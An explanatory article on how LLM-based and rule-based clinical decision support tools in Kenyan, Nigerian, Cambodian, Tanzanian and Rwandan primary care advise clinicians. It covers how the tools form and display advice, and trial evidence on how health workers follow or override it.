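# Clinical decision support in primary care: how software advice and the clinician share judgement and responsibility

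## Software advice and the clinician in primary care

Clinical decision support is software that uses a patient's data to suggest a diagnosis, test, treatment or referral to a health worker. For decades it mostly consisted of reminders and alerts in the electronic medical record, where clinic staff note each visit. More recently, some primary care clinics have connected that record to a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text. The LLM can read free-text notes and write advice on them. The attending clinician, who sees the patient, normally makes the final decision. Whether the software corrects the clinician's mistakes is a separate question from whether the clinician corrects the software's, though people often treat them as one.

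A woman comes to a clinic in Kano, in northern Nigeria, with trouble in a joint of her right leg. The health worker asks about it, measures her blood pressure at 163/107 mmHg (well above normal), records a joint derangement and plans to prescribe naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The note then goes to an LLM, which replies while the patient is still there. The reply recommends measuring her blood pressure again and, if it is still high, treating it before starting naproxen, because drugs of this kind can raise blood pressure. It also recommends checking the joint for swelling, redness and limited movement, to make the vague diagnosis more specific. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) gives this reply as a sample from a study of two private clinics. This economics working paper has not been peer reviewed.

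Software can advise the clinician at several points in even a short visit. It can prompt for missing history, flag a possible problem with the diagnosis or a drug, propose a test or advise against one, or recommend referring the patient. At Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, the software runs whenever a clinician leaves one of five fields in the record: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medications. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe the set-up in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. They work for Penda, Nairobi County and OpenAI, which made the underlying model.

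Njeri, a Kenyan clinical officer, credits Penda's tool, AI Consult, with helping her catch a child's illness. The boy "would have just gone home", she recalls in WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. Instead, she referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started him on medication. One remembered success does not show how often such a tool helps or how often it gives wrong advice.

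### Who makes the decision

In richer countries, the attending clinician is usually a general practitioner (a physician who treats all ages and complaints) or a nurse working alongside one. Much of Africa has too few physicians for that. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial at Penda's clinics. The average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is 3.9.

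Kenya fills the gap largely with clinical officers, mid-level practitioners who diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma and a year's supervised internship. Their patients range from infants with fever to adults with diabetes. Nigeria has community health extension workers, whose three-year diploma concentrates on outreach, basic preventive and curative care, maternal health and referral. A nurse or a medical officer (a fully trained physician) is supposed to supervise them, but in a rural health post the extension worker may be the main provider. Only a small proportion of Nigerian primary care patients see a medical officer, according to the Kano study's public registration, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (AEA RCT Registry). Community health workers have even less training. In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, a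 protocol for a study in Rwanda, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) note that these workers often lack any formal clinical training.

Often no senior clinician is there to give an opinion, and time is short. Brey, Gitau and colleagues (2026) write in *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* that a rural nurse might treat more than 70 patients a day, which leaves under seven minutes for each over eight hours. (Two of the four work for the Gates Foundation, which also funded the Kenyan trial and much of the Kano study.) Penda's clinical officers, in a private urban network with regular audits and peer review, had a median of 11 minutes per patient.

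In Kano, the health workers said that outside the study they would refer 77% of the patients to a physician. The study included patients beyond an extension worker's intended scope, which must raise that figure. But as Abaluck and colleagues point out, extension workers may well treat such patients in understaffed public clinics.

So health workers do need a second opinion. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that, in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from conditions amenable to healthcare occur among people who had already reached the health system. But the shortage of physicians that creates this need also leaves no one to correct the software except the health worker who needed its advice.

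### Rules, scores and language models

*Provision of Digital Primary Health Care Services* (Fava and Lapão, 2024) follows the World Health Organization in defining decision support as digital job aids that combine a person's health information with clinical protocols and the health worker's own knowledge. This definition is broad enough to cover quite different tools.

A rule-based algorithm follows branching rules that experts write in advance, usually from a clinical guideline. A typical branch would be the Kano clinics' typhoid policy, which is to test only if the fever has lasted three days or more and the patient also has abdominal pain, diarrhoea or constipation. The same answers always produce the same advice, and anyone can trace the branch it came from. Penda built such decision trees into its record system in 2019–2020. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines rose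 within 12 months from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, although Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time. The trees covered only some common conditions, and weaknesses in history-taking and diagnosis remained. Rigid logic and heavy data entry have also limited such tools elsewhere.

A risk score turns a handful of measurements into a number, usually the probability of some event within a set time. Researchers fit it to the records of past patients, which gives each measurement a weight. In the common logistic form the risk is

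p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

where the x's are the patient's values (age, blood pressure, smoking) and the b's are the weights. A score of this kind might put a middle-aged smoker's ten-year chance of a heart attack or stroke at 18%. That number recommends nothing by itself. A guideline has to add a threshold for treatment, and somebody has to judge whether this patient resembles the people whose records set the weights. Without a link to some action, Brey and colleagues warn, prediction tools only add to the workload.

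An LLM works from ordinary language. The clinic supplies instructions, a summary of its guidelines and the patient's notes, and the model writes a reply, so it can comment on complaints that no decision tree covers. But it follows rules less reliably. In Kano, the typhoid policy was a line in the instructions, and nothing forced the model to obey it. Under its instructions, the model was to address high blood pressure only alongside signs of severe heart disease, and as a low priority. Yet the reply in the sample advice opened with blood pressure and mentioned no such signs, although the naproxen was a decent reason to mention it. Agweyu and colleagues also worry that training text comes largely from high-income health systems and may fit local diseases and resources poorly. Brey and colleagues favour hybrids that use an LLM as the interface and guideline-derived logic underneath.

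### Dividing the decision

Software can advise before the clinician has reached a judgement, as when a decision tree takes a health worker through the danger signs in a sick child. Such early advice helps most where the worker would not have known what to ask. But there is then no record of what the worker would have done alone, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the advice changed the decision in that case. Early advice can also lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking.

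In another arrangement, the software checks a plan that the clinician has already made. In the Kano study, the health worker wrote a plan, received feedback and wrote a revised plan, and the researchers kept both. AI Consult does much the same less formally, running in the background and raising an alert when it detects a problem. In practice, checking and advising overlap. A comment on the history arrives before the clinician has chosen a diagnosis, so it also serves as advice on that choice.

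A clinician can be a "human in the loop", a person who must accept, change or reject the software's output before it takes effect, whether the advice comes before or after the clinician forms a plan. The term fits less well when the software, or a less trained worker using it, draws up the plan and a physician reviews it later, perhaps from another town. Many clinics can already arrange such reviews through telemedicine between health workers; the Kano community clinic, for example, could reach a physician this way at any time. The physician is in the loop if the prescription waits for their approval, but approval given after the patient has started taking the tablets is an audit.

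Software can also act alone within limits that a clinician has set. A physician might authorise it to raise the dose of a blood pressure drug in steps up to a stated maximum, and to refer the patient back if a reading passes a stated level. The physician uses judgement to set the limits, but no one judges whether each increase is appropriate.

### Four possible cases

If the clinician makes a plan before seeing the software's advice, an evaluator can score both the plan and the advice against a reference standard, which is the judgement or test result treated as correct. Each can be right or wrong, so four combinations are possible.

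| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan right** | Nothing should change | The clinician may abandon a correct plan (misleading) |
| **Plan wrong** | The clinician may correct the plan (rescue) | The error may stand, or another may replace it |

A *rescue* occurs when correct advice leads a clinician to fix a wrong plan. *Misleading* occurs when wrong advice leads a clinician to abandon a correct plan. An *override*, a decision not to follow the advice, can miss a possible rescue or protect the patient from misleading advice. An override rate cannot show how often each happens without a reference standard for judging whether the advice was correct.

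If the clinician only chooses between the original plan and the advice, the net gain in correct decisions is

(share of cases with wrong plan and right advice × rescue rate) − (share with right plan and wrong advice × misleading rate).

In an invented example, the software's advice is right for 80% of patients, whatever the clinician planned, and the clinician follows half of it without being able to tell good advice from bad. A health worker whose own plans are right for 60 patients in 100 corrects 16 wrong plans but abandons 6 right ones, ending with 70 right. A clinician who starts with 90 right corrects 4 and abandons 9, ending with 85. If this stronger clinician could reject all the wrong advice and still followed half of the right advice, the total would rise to 94. The ability to tell good advice from bad therefore matters a great deal, and an average improvement across a clinic can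 hide the fact that clinicians lack it.

Real cases are more complicated than the table. The clinician and the software may both be wrong, because the software has little information beyond what the clinician typed. When Abaluck and colleagues replaced the health workers' account of symptoms and signs with the physicians' own, the model's advice on laboratory tests moved closer to the physicians' decisions, though much disagreement remained. A single reply can also mix good and bad advice, for example by correcting a prescription but giving misleading advice about a test. The Kano model recommended 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of these would have brought the health worker's note closer to the physician's, 35% would have taken it further away, and the rest had no clear direction.

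Physicians can disagree about the reference standard. In Kano, academic physicians who read a selected set of notes rated the assisted plans clearly better than the unassisted ones, while the physicians who had examined the same patients saw no significant difference. In a manual review, the gap came mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academics saw more benefit in the extra care. One reviewer might count the advice to the woman with the bad joint as a rescue, while another might count it as a distraction.

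### Three senses of responsibility

People who describe these systems often say that the clinician "remains responsible". This can mean that the clinician decides what happens to the patient. It can also mean that the clinician must explain the decision to an employer or a professional body, such as the Clinical Officers Council of Kenya, and may be penalised for it. A third meaning is having to compensate the patient for harm, which may fall to the clinician, the clinic, an insurer or the software's maker, depending on the law.

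Agweyu and colleagues write that treating clinicians in the Kenyan trial "retained full responsibility for patient management decisions". This makes clear who decided, but not who would have been liable if wrong advice had injured someone. The Kano health workers drafted plans, but for ethical reasons a physician treated every patient, so no one received a drug on a health worker's decision alone and the health workers had little to answer for. That may have made them more willing to try the advice than they would be in ordinary practice, though the study could not test this.

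Elsewhere the three can fall on different people, or all on someone who had little choice. Brey and colleagues expect frontline workers to remain accountable, and they warn that AI without training, supervision and defined accountability can shift liability onto clinicians already under strain. A nurse with seven minutes per patient formally makes the decision and must answer for it, even if she had neither the time nor the knowledge to check the advice. A remote physician who signs a batch of plans at the end of the day may answer for choices that a health worker and software made that morning.

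## How the software forms its advice and puts it on the screen

A health worker's chance of catching bad advice depends partly on how the software produced it and what the screen shows. Rule-based algorithms and LLMs differ in both. A fever app in Cambodia shows how a rule-based algorithm works in practice, and AI Consult, Penda's tool in Kenya, shows how an LLM does.

The Cambodian app, EDAM (Electronic clinical Decision support for Acute fever Management), runs offline on a tablet in health centres in Battambang province. The staff are medical officers, midwives and nurses with limited formal training. Malaria has become much rarer there, and the staff have few ways of telling the other causes of fever apart, so many patients get antibiotics they do not need. Chew, Wynberg and colleagues set out the app's rules in *Evaluation of an electronic clinical decision support algorithm to improve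 primary care* (2024), before the app's trial began.

### A child with a fever

For example, a health worker might see a six-year-old girl who has had a fever since yesterday, with a sore throat and a runny nose. The health worker enters her age and her temperature, 38.2°C. EDAM covers patients aged one or over with a fever in the past 24 hours (or an abnormally low temperature), unless the illness began more than 14 days ago, follows an injury or comes within three days of a routine vaccination. For anyone else, the software shows a message advising the health worker to carry on as usual, and the algorithm stops.

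To look for danger signs, the health worker next measures the girl's pulse and breathing rate, checks how alert she is, and clips on a pulse oximeter, a sensor that estimates the oxygen in her blood. At her age, the danger signs from these checks are a pulse below 70 or above 150, 40 or more breaths a minute, an oxygen saturation below 90%, and responding only to voice or pain. It is also a danger sign if she cannot drink, vomits everything, has convulsions, has become confused, or cannot sit, stand or walk unaided. A single danger sign ends the algorithm, and the app then recommends a malaria test, an antibiotic and immediate referral to hospital.

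The cut-offs change abruptly with age. A pulse of 135 is acceptable at eleven, is a reason to send the patient to hospital at twelve, and is acceptable again at fifteen. There may be a reason for this, but anyone who reads the table can see the jumps and object to them.

The girl has no danger signs, so the health worker goes through a checklist of symptoms, which the app uses to classify her illness as an upper respiratory tract infection. A rapid malaria test is negative; if it were positive, she would get an antimalarial drug. Because of the respiratory infection, the app also calls for a test of C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises in the blood during inflammation. *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* (2017) explains that *e-POCT*, an earlier algorithm for Tanzanian children, used CRP to help distinguish bacterial from viral illness. The girl's CRP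 test needs a drop of blood from her finger and gives a result in under five minutes, but only as a range.

The last column below comes from the trial report, *Impact of an electronic clinical decision support algorithm (eCDSA) on antibiotic prescribing* (Wynberg, Mishra and colleagues, 2026).

| CRP (mg/L) | Guidance in the app | Patients with this result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Reassure the patient that an antibiotic is not needed | 367 (24%) |
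| 10 to 80 | The same, unless the health worker fears harm without an antibiotic | 972 (64%) |
| Above 80 | Prescribe an antibiotic | 171 (11%) |

The girl's CRP result is between 10 and 40. EDAM displays a suggested diagnosis and a plan without antibiotics, and the health worker explains when to bring her back. But the plan allows an exception for clinical judgement, and nearly two-thirds of the trial's CRP results fell in the range where that exception applies. The rule is therefore least definite for the largest group of patients, and depends on the judgement of the health workers the app was meant to help. Even in the lowest CRP range, the app recommended antibiotics for 61 of the 367 patients, presumably because of something else in their records.

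A health worker who disagrees can override the plan and enter a reason. In the trial, health workers followed EDAM's advice on both antibiotics and referral for about half of the patients.

### Writing the rules

People have to choose each of these cut-offs. For EDAM, five specialists wrote the diagnostic rules and Cambodian doctors worked out the treatment plans. Provincial health officials and the deputy director of the national malaria centre then approved the algorithm. The health workers who were to use it did not assess its clinical content until a training workshop, which Wynberg and colleagues think was too late.

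ePOCT+, the successor to e-POCT, went through a longer process. It covers sick children in Tanzania, Rwanda, Senegal, Kenya and India, and Tan, Cobuccio and colleagues (2023) describe its development in *ePOCT+ and the medAL-suite*. The team started from the Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI), a set of World Health Organization charts for treating sick children where resources are scarce. To these they added national guidelines on matters that IMCI leaves out, such as injuries and urinary infections.

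Guidelines are written for people, who can cope with vague wording, but an algorithm needs a definite answer at every decision point, so the team had to do a good deal of interpretation. They also had to consider whether a nurse in a small dispensary could assess each sign reliably. For example, capillary refill time (how long pressed skin takes to regain its colour) helps to predict severe illness, but the team left it out because Tanzanian health workers doubted that measuring it was feasible in primary care.

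Then there is the question of how strict each rule should be. ePOCT+ looks for severe illness first, with rules meant to catch as many dangerous cases as possible, even if some children go to hospital unnecessarily. Only afterwards do stricter rules pick out the children who need an antibiotic. The reason is Bayes' theorem, which in this setting says

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio,

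where the likelihood ratio measures how much more often a given result occurs in children with the condition than in those without it. Suppose a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10. If 20 in 100 children like this one need an antibiotic, a positive result raises the chance to about 71%. If only 5 in 100 do, the same result raises it to about 34%, and most of the children who test positive still don't need the drug. Few children over two months old without severe illness need antibiotics, so ePOCT+ adds a CRP test at several forks to make the evidence stronger. For a child with other illnesses, who is more likely to need treatment, a lower CRP cut-off can be enough.

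EDAM's danger signs show the drawback of using broad criteria. The app recommended hospital for 376 of 2,324 patients, and health workers complained that some of the signs were not specific enough, although they came from international guidelines.

National authorities can change the rules as well as approve them. *The Tools for Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (TIMCI) study protocol* (Beynon, Langet and colleagues, 2024) lists the oxygen saturation levels at which four health ministries wanted children sent to hospital. India, Kenya and Tanzania chose anything below 90%, and Senegal chose 92%. A child with a saturation of 91% would get an urgent referral in Senegal, but in Kenya that reading would not be enough by itself. In Tanzania and Rwanda, each member of the review panel gave an opinion on the disputed branches in turn, and the panel then discussed them and took a majority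 vote.

After approval, the rules must be turned into software, and a programmer can make mistakes when translating a doctor's flow chart into code. Tan and colleagues built a program called medAL-*creator* to remove that step. Clinicians with no programming experience drag the questions and branches into place on a screen, and a second program, medAL-*reader*, runs the result on the health worker's tablet. The team checked drug doses by hand against weight and age, worked through more than 500 cases at their desks and then tried the tool on over 200 patients. One child arrived with convulsions during another patient's consultation. The clinician put the tablet down, treated the child from memory and gave the wrong class and dose of antibiotic, so ePOCT+ now has an emergency button.

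### How AI Consult works

Clinicians using Penda's first LLM tool, in February 2024, had to press a button and choose what to have reviewed. They used it in only about 60% of visits. The January 2025 version starts automatically whenever the clinician leaves one of the five fields in the record.

Penda also tried running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but this was too late, because the clinician had usually explained the plan by then and found it awkward to take back. Running the check when the clinician left a field caused a different problem in an early version. Closing a red alert counted as leaving the field where the clinician was still typing, which set off another check of the half-written note. That check could produce another alert, and so on.

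When a check starts, the record system sends everything written about the visit so far, without the patient's name or other identifiers, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It also sends a prompt, written by Penda, that describes the clinics and the diseases common in Kenya, summarises the relevant guidelines, defines the part of the visit under review, and gives examples of problems that deserve each level of alert. The model must return a colour, a reason for it, and an action for the clinician to consider. Korom and colleagues report that Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower models that might have reasoned better, because advice that arrives after the clinician has moved on is little use. After some re-engineering, replies took under three seconds on average.

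Green appears as a tick and means the model has flagged no concern. Yellow appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change the plan.

In EDAM, someone who wants fewer referrals can edit a number. AI Consult has no such setting, so Penda adjusted its alerts by rewriting the explanations and examples in the prompt and checking whether the replies changed. Penda added an example that made missing vital signs trigger a red alert. The early red alerts for gaps in the patient's history were reasonable, but following them all would have required too drastic a change in how the clinics worked, so Penda made that standard more lenient.

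OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) includes a real exchange about a patient whom a clinician had diagnosed with acute bacterial tonsillitis. The patient's blood count also showed a low haemoglobin (9.9 g/dL) and unusually small red cells. The model flagged that the diagnosis left out this anaemia, and suggested looking for a cause, "such as iron deficiency or chronic disease", and considering iron tests. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the record. This was better than ignoring the anaemia, but it recorded one possible cause as a diagnosis, and the final record lists no new test.

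The clinician, not AI Consult, changes the record, and each change can trigger another check. If the new entry resolves the problem, the red alert usually turns yellow or green. But a clinician can clear an alert about a missing examination either by examining the patient or by typing that the examination was normal without doing it. The model cannot distinguish the two, so the record is weak evidence of what happened in the consultation. Advice copied into the notes also becomes part of the text for the next check, where a suggested diagnosis may look like the clinician's own conclusion.

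### What never reaches the software

If a nurse listening to a child's chest misses the crackles of pneumonia and writes "chest clear", a rule-based algorithm will follow the branch for a clear chest, and an LLM will treat the chest as normal. Both will probably repeat her mistake, and their agreement may make her more confident that the chest is clear.

Software handles a missing entry better than a wrong one. An algorithm can require a breathing rate before it continues, and AI Consult can show a red alert when the vital signs are missing. But in early tests of ePOCT+, busy clinicians who hadn't counted a child's breaths couldn't continue, and Tan and colleagues feared that they would invent a figure. The app now lets them estimate some measurements, but warns that measuring is better. EDAM lets health workers leave instrument readings blank.

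An honest answer can still mislead the software if the question is too crude. EDAM asks yes-or-no questions about symptoms. In *Lessons from the field*, Mishra, Wynberg and colleagues (2026) watched health workers use it and found that inexperienced ones struggled to decide when vomiting or lethargy was bad enough to count. Some patients ended up with an inaccurate history and an inappropriate referral. Some health workers also finished the entry from memory after the patient had left. At Penda, too, some clinicians wrote their notes late, when the patient might already be collecting the medicine, so Penda coached them to type during the visit.

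Staff at Penda filed 12 patient safety reports during the 2025 study. Korom and colleagues write that AI Consult could not have changed the outcome in three of them, because nobody had entered the crucial detail or the patient had left before care was complete.

Bedside tests make the software less dependent on the clinician's own observations. Beynon and colleagues point out that clinical signs do not reliably reveal low blood oxygen, so an oximeter gives both the clinician and the algorithm new information. In the Rwandan trial of ePOCT+, reported in *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* (2026), health centres gained oximetry and tests for haemoglobin and CRP, which they did not normally offer to children. Still, the software may call for a test only after the clinician has recorded the right symptom. EDAM, for example, does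 not prompt for a CRP test if the patient's respiratory symptoms haven't been entered.

### Before or after the clinician's plan

EDAM and ePOCT+ guide the consultation from the start, so they can prompt for an oxygen reading or a breath count, which a later check of the notes could not recover if it was missed. But Mishra and colleagues timed the EDAM assessment at a median of 29 minutes, whereas health workers said they usually dealt with a fever in under five. The true difference may be smaller, because the researchers deliberately chose health centres where enrolment was going badly and the five-minute figure is the staff's own estimate. On busy days, some health workers appeared to take shortcuts.

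Tan and colleagues made the clinician's overall judgement one of the app's inputs, to keep clinicians from following the app blindly. The clinician decides, for instance, whether a child looks unwell or has "severe difficult breathing needing referral". This shortens the questionnaire and keeps the clinician involved, although nobody yet knows how well such impressions predict illness in these clinics.

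AI Consult gives advice only after the clinician has written something. By then the clinician may already have a plan, which is harder to change than to make. Repeated checks can also give conflicting advice as the notes grow, and one Penda clinician complained that the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management".

The effect on visit length is unclear. Korom and colleagues found that the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it, and the gap was wider in visits that set off more checks. In the later randomised trial, Agweyu and colleagues found that the median was the same in both groups.

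### Interruptions and alert fatigue

A notification behind a bell icon takes little of the clinician's time, but the clinician may never open it. A window that blocks the screen is hard to overlook, but if it appears too often, clinicians learn to dismiss it without reading, a habit known as alert fatigue. They may then dismiss an important warning along with the rest.

Alerts cause fatigue when they are wrong, and also when they are correct but clinicians can't act on them. Early versions of AI Consult flagged children's records that lacked a blood pressure, which Penda does not routinely measure in children, or recommended tests that the clinics did not have. Penda removed these alerts by changing the prompt. At first, nothing appeared when the model had no concern, and clinicians waited in case an alert was coming, so the software now shows a green tick.

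In the 2025 study, the first check in at least one category produced a red alert in 45% of visits by clinicians with the tool at the start, and in 35% by the end. At these rates, a clinician who sees 20 patients would be interrupted at least once in seven to nine of those visits.

The best recent figures on overrides in primary care come from Agweyu and colleagues, whose expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the 2025 trial at Penda. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The override rate is 23% if partial compliance counts as following the advice, and 80% if it does not. Neither number measures alert fatigue, because a clinician may override an alert after reading it carefully.

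At Penda, in the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left almost as many visits with an unresolved red alert as colleagues whose alerts the system recorded but did not display. Penda's reviewers thought the alerts were generally good. But the system was slow at the time and alerts did not always appear, so some clinicians who seemed to be ignoring the advice had probably never seen it.

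### Showing reasons and confidence

Tan and colleagues added a simple view of the decision tree to medAL-*reader* after clinicians said they didn't always understand why the app had reached a diagnosis. A nurse who can see the reason may notice that the diagnosis depends on a breathing rate she only estimated. The app also highlights answers that will lead to a referral, because some clinicians had ticked them without realising this. The highlighting may make clinicians more careful, but it could equally help someone who has already decided against a referral to pick the answer that avoids it.

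AI Consult's rationale is easier to read than a decision tree, but a clinician cannot trace the reasoning behind the advice as they could in a tree. The model generates the rationale along with the colour, and it can sound plausible whether or not it reflects how the model chose the colour. The clinician can still usefully check the facts the rationale cites against the patient. Longer explanations also take longer to read, which is a real drawback when the waiting room is full.

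Neither EDAM nor AI Consult gives a percentage for how likely its advice is to be right. AI Consult's red alert comes closest, but Penda uses it for problems where harm is either likely or severe. Red can therefore mean that moderate harm is likely, or that severe harm is possible but unlikely. A separate confidence signal could distinguish the two and might help clinicians to resist wrong advice, provided that the model is right more often when the signal shows higher confidence. Otherwise, the signal would make the advice look more reliable than it is.

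Colours can mislead too. When physicians later rated a sample of Penda's visits, they found diagnostic errors in 46% of those where the last check of the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. Treatment errors followed the same order, at 68%, 54% and 34%, so a clinician who takes the green tick as proof that the treatment is correct will be wrong about one time in three by the physicians' standard. For the choice of tests, the error rate was around 30% whatever the colour. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

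## How health workers follow, adapt or refuse the advice

In a Cambodian trial of EDAM, the fever app, health workers declined at least part of the app's advice for half of their patients. Wynberg and colleagues, who published the trial in January 2026, mainly wanted to find out whether the app would reduce antibiotic prescribing. The trial ran in 30 rural and peri-urban health centres in Battambang province from May 2024 to January 2025 and enrolled 4,752 patients. Half of the centres, chosen at random, used the app, and the other half provided their usual care.

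Health workers prescribed antibiotics to 56.1% of patients at the centres with the app and 60.5% at the others. After adjustment for age and sex, the difference was 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) ran from a 24-point fall to a 15-point rise, so the researchers could not tell whether the app reduced prescribing, increased it or made no difference. There was no clear difference in referrals or recovery either. Health workers sent about 2% of patients to hospital in both groups, and about 94% said they had fully recovered within a week.

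### Why 4,752 patients were too few

Patients at one health centre see the same few staff, who tend to treat them alike. The second patient there therefore tells researchers less than a patient from a different centre would. The intra-cluster correlation coefficient (ICC) measures this likeness. It is 0 if patients at the same centre are no more alike than patients from different centres, and 1 if each centre treats everybody the same way. A rough formula converts the number of patients enrolled into the number of unrelated patients who would give as much information:

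effective number = patients enrolled / (1 + (patients per centre − 1) × ICC).

The researchers had planned for 4,560 patients and an ICC of 0.025, which gives an effective sample size of about 950. The ICC turned out to be 0.43, so the 4,752 patients they enrolled gave an effective sample size of only about 70. With 30 centres and that ICC, the effective sample size cannot exceed 70 however many patients each centre enrols, so a much more precise estimate would have required more centres.

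One centre with the app prescribed no antibiotics, which the researchers confirmed with its staff, while a centre without the app prescribed them to 95.7% of its patients. The comparison group's rate of 60.5% was also far above the starting rate of about 25% that the team had expected, and the 18.2% that an earlier study had found among fever patients in the same part of Cambodia. Wynberg and colleagues suspect that each centre's own habits affected prescribing more than the protocol did.

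### What the Cambodian health workers refused

At the centres with the app, health workers followed its advice on both antibiotics and referral for 50.1% of patients. The separate figures for antibiotics and referral are much less even.

| Advice from the app | Patients | Health worker did the same |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe an antibiotic | 813 | 615 (75.7%) |
| Do not prescribe an antibiotic | 1,511 | 822 (54.4%) |
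| Refer to hospital | 376 | 25 (6.7%) |
| Do not refer | 1,948 | 1,928 (99.0%) |

When health workers overrode the app's advice on antibiotics, they usually did so to prescribe them. They gave antibiotics to 689 patients against the app's advice and withheld them from 198 for whom it recommended them. Had they followed the app every time, 35% of patients would have received antibiotics instead of 56%, so the app's rules could have brought prescribing well below the level in the comparison group.

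But "refusal" is a little too strong a word for some of the 689 prescriptions. In 463 of them, about two-thirds, the patient's CRP blood test was between 10 and 80 mg/L, where EDAM allows an exception for clinical judgement. The trial data do not show how many of these 463 prescriptions came from real concern about the patient and how many from habit. The 100 patients who got antibiotics against the app's advice with a CRP below 10 mg/L are harder to explain.

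### Were the refusals mistakes?

Referral looks like the clearest case of health workers judging better than the app. The app recommended referring 16% of patients to hospital, eight times the share that the comparison centres referred. Only 101 patients had a recorded danger sign, so most of these recommendations were presumably based on less serious findings. Of the patients whom health workers did not refer, only 0.3% went into hospital or died within a week (five of 1,948 at centres with the app, six of 2,038 at the others). Wynberg and colleagues conclude that staff departed from the referral advice without apparent harm.

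That 0.3% does not show whether health workers were right to overrule the app, because it covers everyone who was not referred and could be reached afterwards, and the app had not recommended hospital for most of them. The relevant group is the 351 patients for whom the app advised referral and the health worker decided against it. The published totals do not show how many of the five severe outcomes at the app's centres occurred in this group. If all five did, the group's rate was at least 1.4% and everyone else's was zero, which would mean that the app had picked out the right people. If none did, the health workers' decisions look sensible.

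Even if none of the 351 had a severe outcome, the true risk could still be nearly 1%. The researchers also failed to reach 331 of the unreferred patients at the app's centres in the first week. Severe outcomes are counted partly by hospital admission, so a patient whose family could not afford the journey to hospital would appear to have done well.

The antibiotic decisions are no easier to judge. Most fevers of this kind get better with or without antibiotics, and a telephone call a week later cannot detect the main harm of unnecessary use, which is resistant bacteria. Nobody independently assessed whether each patient needed antibiotics. Wynberg and colleagues suggest that future trials should measure appropriate prescribing instead of total prescribing.

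### Trials in which prescribing fell

Decision support has greatly reduced antibiotic use elsewhere, most of all with ALMANACH, an algorithm for Tanzanian children under five. Shao, Rambaud-Althaus and colleagues (2015), in *New Algorithm for Managing Childhood Illness Using Mobile Technology (ALMANACH)*, compared two health facilities that used it with two that did not. With ALMANACH, 15.4% of children received antibiotics, compared with 84.3% without it. After a week, 97.3% of the ALMANACH children were well, compared with 92.0% of the others.

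But the two clinicians who used ALMANACH were study staff whom the researchers had trained to follow it strictly. They found an infection that called for antibiotics in 130 of 842 children and prescribed antibiotics for 130. This is good evidence of what happens when clinicians follow the algorithm, but it doesn't show that ordinary staff would follow it. At the other two facilities, the regular clinicians diagnosed such an infection in 38.7% of children but gave antibiotics to more than twice that share, so better diagnosis alone would not have stopped the extra prescriptions.

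ePOCT+, the later algorithm for children, had a more realistic test. Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023), in *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, randomly divided 40 Tanzanian primary care facilities into two equal groups and enrolled 44,306 consultations with children under 15. The facilities' own nurses and clinical officers used the app and could reject its advice. They prescribed antibiotics in 23.2% of first consultations, against 70.1% under usual care. The share of children who had not improved after a week, or had gone into hospital unexpectedly, was almost the same (3.7% and 3.8%).

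These prescribing figures leave out consultations in which the clinician did not finish the electronic record. Those made up almost a quarter of consultations at the ePOCT+ facilities, and some clinicians may have abandoned the app because they disagreed with it. When the researchers assumed that every child with an unfinished record had received an antibiotic, the adjusted difference shrank from 46 percentage points to 34, which is still large.

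The clinicians also reported their own prescriptions. As a check, Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2024), in *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*, had observers watch 225 consultations in each group. According to a 2026 review, *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*, the observers saw clinicians prescribe antibiotics in 37.3% of consultations at ePOCT+ facilities and 76.4% at the others. The fall was real, then, but the clinicians' records probably made it look somewhat bigger than it was. (The observed children were all under five, which may explain part of the gap.)

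The Rwandan trial of ePOCT+, published in February 2026, had similar results. The researchers did not randomise the 32 health centres. They chose which would start with the app and tried to balance the two groups. *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* reports that nurses prescribed antibiotics in 24.5% of completed consultations with the app and 70.5% without it. If every unfinished record is counted as an antibiotic prescription, the rates are 43.3% and 80.0%, and the researchers think the real reduction is closer to the difference between these. Hospital admissions were about twice as common in the group with the app. Among completed consultations, though, admissions did not change significantly when the other centres adopted the app five months later, so the first group may have had sicker children.

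Nurses in the Rwandan study rejected about a quarter of the diagnoses that the app proposed. They rarely rejected an antibiotic it suggested, but about a quarter of the antibiotics they prescribed were their own additions. As in Cambodia, the overrides tended to increase treatment. The researchers think that a quarter is too many to be special cases outside the guidelines, and they recommend more mentoring. Their explanation is plausible, but they would have to review the cases to know.

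### What differed between the countries

Chance and clustering cannot explain the whole gap between EDAM and ePOCT+. The Tanzanian facilities also varied widely (ICC 0.3), but the 46-point fall was large enough to detect despite that variation. EDAM's confidence interval makes a fall of more than 24 points unlikely. The Cambodian centres had nearly as much room to improve, since they started from 60%.

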